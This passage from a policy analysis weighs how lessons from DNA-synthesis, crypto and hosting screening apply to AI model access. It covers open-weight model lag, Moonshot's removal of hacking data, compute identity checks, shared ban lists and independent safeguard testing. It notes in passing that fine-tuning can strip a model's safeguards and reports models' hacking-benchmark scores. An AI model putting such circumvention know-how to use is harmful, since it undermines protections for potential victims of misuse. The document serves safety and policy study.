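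Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, also doubts Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. It probably had no choice about the new classifier in June. The November pause is better evidence of conviction, since no government order is known to have required it.

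Anthropic had commercial reasons to look careful, too. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. A visible sacrifice could help it keep the staff and customers who had chosen it for its reputation.

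Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because some buyers may have been responding to something other than the pause. Amodei announced several other things in the same essay, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

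Amodei also wants a law that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. If competitors had to meet the same standard before each release, Anthropic would lose fewer customers to them while it improved its own classifiers. DNA companies that already screen have asked for a mandate for much the same reason.

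## Which lessons carry over to access to AI models?

The main difference between AI and the three older industries is that a customer refused by an AI company can download an open-weight model and run it without anyone's permission, while a customer refused by a DNA company still has to find another company to make the molecule. The table compares the industries on what refused customers can do next and on five other conditions that affected screening in the earlier evidence.

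| Condition | DNA synthesis | Crypto exchanges | Hosting | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of providers | About 200 make genes | Many, but Binance handled about 60% of spot trading in 2022 | Hundreds at least | Four main sellers of closed models, many more developers of open ones |
| Cost of one check against one sale | $1.18 to $14.04 against $70 to $210 | Small beside the trading that checks may drive away | One phone call can cost several months' profit | Tiny for software, about 1,000 times the sale for a person |
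| Does a request reveal intent? | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Can investigators trace harm to the provider? | With difficulty | Often, if the exchange keeps records | Often, though a reseller may hide the customer | Often, unless the user runs a downloaded copy |
| Does misuse hurt the provider? | Little | Little, apart from penalties | Yes for spam, little for phishing | Yes if someone copies its model, otherwise mainly through government action |
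| Can a refused customer do without the provider? | Only with another supplier or a benchtop machine | Yes, on another exchange | Yes, with another host | Yes, if an open-weight model is good enough |

### Where the older evidence applies

The small number of closed-model companies should make cooperation easier. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes a far more crowded market for open ones. Five large DNA suppliers agreed on a screening protocol, and each had enough of the market to suffer if a scandal hurt the whole industry. Each of the four AI companies also has enough of its market to suffer in that way, but a small developer that releases a model for free does not.

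Cost pushes AI companies towards checking requests with software, though it still makes sense for people to check accounts. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives that model's price as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, so a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 1.4 cents. Checking a DNA customer by hand costs $14.04. A manual review at that cost would equal the price of about 1,000 such requests, but only 7 per cent of the first month's revenue from a business that spends $200 a month.

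Checking who the customer is matters more for AI because requests are harder to interpret. A DNA company can compare a sequence with a list of known hazards, whereas a question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from someone who has to fix it. A user can also split a suspicious task into harmless-looking parts. But Binance and many of the firms that set up companies for clients did these customer checks badly.

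The hosting evidence suggests that AI companies are most likely to stop misuse voluntarily when it hurts their own business. Internet service providers dealt with spam, which disrupted their own service, long before spyware, which didn't. An AI company loses sales if a competitor copies its model and may lose access to the market if the government objects to its safeguards. It loses much less when a customer uses its model to defraud strangers, so it will probably put less effort into preventing that.

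### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed models on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model's score on a common index with the first publicly available closed model to match it. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

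These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

Models with similar general scores can also differ in dangerous skills. In the summer of 2026, British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3, the previous version of Moonshot's model. On one set of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 tasks on average, according to TechInformed. Forkast reported that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5.

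Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that another open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### American companies already use them

Many honest customers find open models good enough. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies across the economy already use Chinese models and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

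Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers.

An AI company that refuses too many legitimate requests could therefore lose customers to a free alternative as well as to its usual competitors, but the report is weak evidence that this is happening. The chairs attribute the adoption of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best, and do not list refusals among the main reasons. They are also advocates who want the government to support American open models.

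### What Moonshot removed from its model

Moonshot can't check the people who download its models, so it tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing the weights. During training, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later training stage (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

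Moonshot tested two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released version failed twice as often, but it kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent.

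An attacker can also choose a different model. On the same test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, about halfway between Moonshot's two versions. As with DNA synthesis, one developer's restraint achieves less if others don't show the same restraint.

Removing the security material doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model might still have scored higher with the material included. Moonshot ran the hacking test itself, so the figures from that test call for some caution.

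A provider can't reserve trusted access to an open model for verified security specialists, because everyone downloads the same version. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

Moonshot's stated reason was that open models should not extend what AI can do in hacking. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid more trouble with the US government, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Whatever its reasons, an open-weight developer gave up a little capability without a law requiring it to.

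### Do open models make screening futile?

The argument that screening is futile starts from the fact that nobody can recall a downloaded model. The safeguards inside the model don't help much. The agencies that tested Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that users can remove such protections by training a model further. A DNA buyer may not know which suppliers screen, but anyone can look up which AI models are open. In the simplified model of DNA orders used earlier, a complete public list of the companies that screened removed all the protection from screening.

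The argument is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success without AI, 6 per cent with the best open model and 10 per cent with the best closed one. If there were no open models, perfect screening by the closed-model companies would lower the attacker's chance from 10 to 2 per cent. With the open model available, screening lowers it only to 6 per cent, which is half the reduction. If the open model became as useful to the attacker as the closed one, screening would not lower the chance at all.

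Users can also narrow the gap themselves. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more computing power on each task. They warn that this may lead malicious users to choose open models instead of trying to defeat a closed model's safeguards.

One reply is that screening still delays misuse. If software companies need four months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, a three-month delay before an open model can find them cuts the dangerous period from four months to one. The same delay helps much less against a disease. If a vaccine takes two years to reach most people, three months reduces the dangerous period only from 24 months to 21. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine,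 even though the rollout was the fastest in history.

Another reply is that using an open model takes effort. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent the machines or use a company that hosts the model, and that company could screen their requests. These obstacles probably would not stop determined criminals, since those who used bulletproof hosting accepted higher prices and occasional suspensions. The obstacles would do more to stop someone acting on impulse or without technical skill.

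Screening by closed-model companies may have slowed open models' progress at hacking. American officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking, and The Decoder suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weak results. The accusation is unproven, however, and any effect was brief, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking three months later.

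The futility argument is therefore strongest for things that open models can already do and weakest for things that only the newest closed models can do. A company that screens for things open models can already do annoys its customers and protects few people. The classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026 seems to have had this problem.

### Identity checks by sellers of computing power

Anyone who trains or runs a large model needs a lot of computing power, and most people rent it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading AI model. The companies would verify who owns the customer, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.

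This would give cloud companies a legal reason to check customers whose misuse costs the companies nothing. The checks would be cheap compared with the sale. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million. When the cloud industry argued against a similar US proposal, it quoted a bank survey in which the highest figure for a review was $4,500, which is less than 0.01 per cent of that training cost.

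One objection is privacy. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and some sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from looking. Egan and Heim answer that a company can learn a lot from its billing records, which show how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software using signals like these has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who disguise their work.

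Another objection is that customers could split their work between several sellers or move to countries with weaker rules. This is much easier for someone who only runs a finished model than for a developer training one, who wants thousands of closely connected chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips, so that person would also stay well below Egan and Heim's threshold. The scheme could help the government find a company that is secretly training a dangerous model, but it would miss most people who download one.

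A lower threshold would catch more of them, but cloud companies would have to identify huge numbers of ordinary customers. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training does.

The history of banking suggests that the duty would need serious penalties to be effective. For more than a decade after 1972, American regulators did not enforce the law that required banks to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, though some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Binance's record also suggests that serious penalties are needed. MaxiDed's record shows that a reseller can hide the real user even from a seller that checks its customers.

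### One credential for AI companies and DNA suppliers

The shared credential that IFP proposes for DNA customers would also work with AI companies, and Sentinel Bio is already supporting work on such a system. Without it, a researcher who uses three DNA suppliers and two AI companies might go through five checks, which would cost $70.20 at the manual price, instead of one check at $14.04. The credential would also reduce the sales companies lose when customers get tired of waiting.

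A shared system could also connect evidence from AI and DNA companies. An AI company may see somebody ask how to alter a virus, and a DNA company may see an order for part of the same virus, but neither knows what the other has seen. IFP expects a shared system to reveal suspicious patterns across companies. Researchers would have to accept that someone could link their questions to their orders, and some may prefer to avoid the system for that reason.

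The combination is useful because DNA companies can partly make up for the AI companies' main weakness. Someone who gets biological advice from an open model still needs the DNA, and IFP says people can't easily make gene-length DNA at home. Hacking usually has no similar physical step, so a credential for security specialists would lack this second check.

Some of Binance's brokers tried to attract clients by making identity checks easier. The issuer of the credential would be tempted to do the same if it earned a fee for each approval. Auditing the issuer would reduce this risk, as would paying it the same amount whether it approves or refuses an applicant.

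### Sharing lists of banned accounts

A person banned by one AI company can usually open an account with a competitor. If companies shared their lists of banned users, a ban would be more likely to stop that person, and partial screening needs this most if it is to work. The House committees also recommend sharing more information about threats.

Internet service providers are the best precedent for AI companies sharing warnings about accounts, because they already act on one another's complaints. The DNA synthesis consortium is less encouraging, since its members seem to make little use of their warning system. A company pays to investigate an account, but its competitors get much of the benefit of the warning, so some may use others' warnings without contributing their own. Internet providers have a stronger reason to contribute because they need one another's help during attacks.

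Competition law may also discourage sharing. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have said sharing information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but sharing customer lists might need clearer protection. Cryptographic methods also let two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

Sharing ban lists makes false positives much more harmful. If a company with 50 million users wrongly bans one in 10,000, 5,000 people lose access. They can still use one of the other three companies, but if all four share a list, they may be shut out of every one, much as small charities can lose every bank account when banks avoid the same risks. People would need a way to appeal, and companies should probably share only bans for serious misuse. The lists would also do little to stop someone from creating new accounts under false names unless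 the companies verified identities.

### Independent tests of safeguards

Outside testers can pose as dangerous users and report how often a company's safeguards stop them. A company that does poorly could then lose customers or face a penalty before anyone is harmed. This would strengthen the incentives from reputation and liability, which are weak when nobody can see how well a company screens.

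Experience in the older industries strongly supports testing, because self-reporting was a poor guarantee under both the 2024 US framework for DNA synthesis and the American chemical industry's code. IFP wants permanent organisations to run the tests, with government backing in the long term.

Testing is easier in AI than in DNA synthesis because a tester needs only an account, not a laboratory address. Governments have already begun testing models. NIST measured Kimi K3's hacking ability, and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests open models on single skills and on whole simulated attacks. These tests mostly measure what a model can do. Testing whether a company's account checks and human reviewers catch misuse would be closer to the covert tests of DNA companies.

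Publishing the results could show attackers which company is the weakest, just as public lists of DNA companies that screen could. The danger is smaller with AI models because attackers already know that no one screens the users of open models. Testers would still need to keep secret any methods that work for getting past the safeguards. They would also have to repeat the tests often. Anthropic changed its classifiers several times between June and November 2026, so a yearly certificate would soon have been out of date.

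### Purchase conditions for AI

Governments could buy AI services only from companies whose safeguards pass independent tests, and could require contractors and grant recipients to do the same. An AI company would then gain business by screening well. Such incentives can work even across borders, as they did when the German DNA provider upgraded its screening.

The condition would be harder to apply to open models. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so there was no purchase to regulate, as there is when a university buys DNA. The rule would have to cover the models an organisation uses, and the House committees found that this use is hard to track. Delaying the rule could also make it harder to comply with. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

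*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work. The ban would depend on a model's origin, so it would give developers no new reason to screen. A contractor could replace Kimi, a Chinese model, with Amazon's Ergo, but Amazon can't check who downloads its model either. The chairs also want more American open models, which might reduce dependence on China but would give people refused by closed-model companies another option.

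A condition aimed at misuse could instead require open-weight developers to let outsiders test a model before release and to remove dangerous capabilities beyond what is already freely available. Moonshot's experience suggests that developers can do some of this at little apparent cost. But as with DNA, the condition would influence only developers who want business from the government or its contractors, and an attacker could still download a model from a developer who doesn't.
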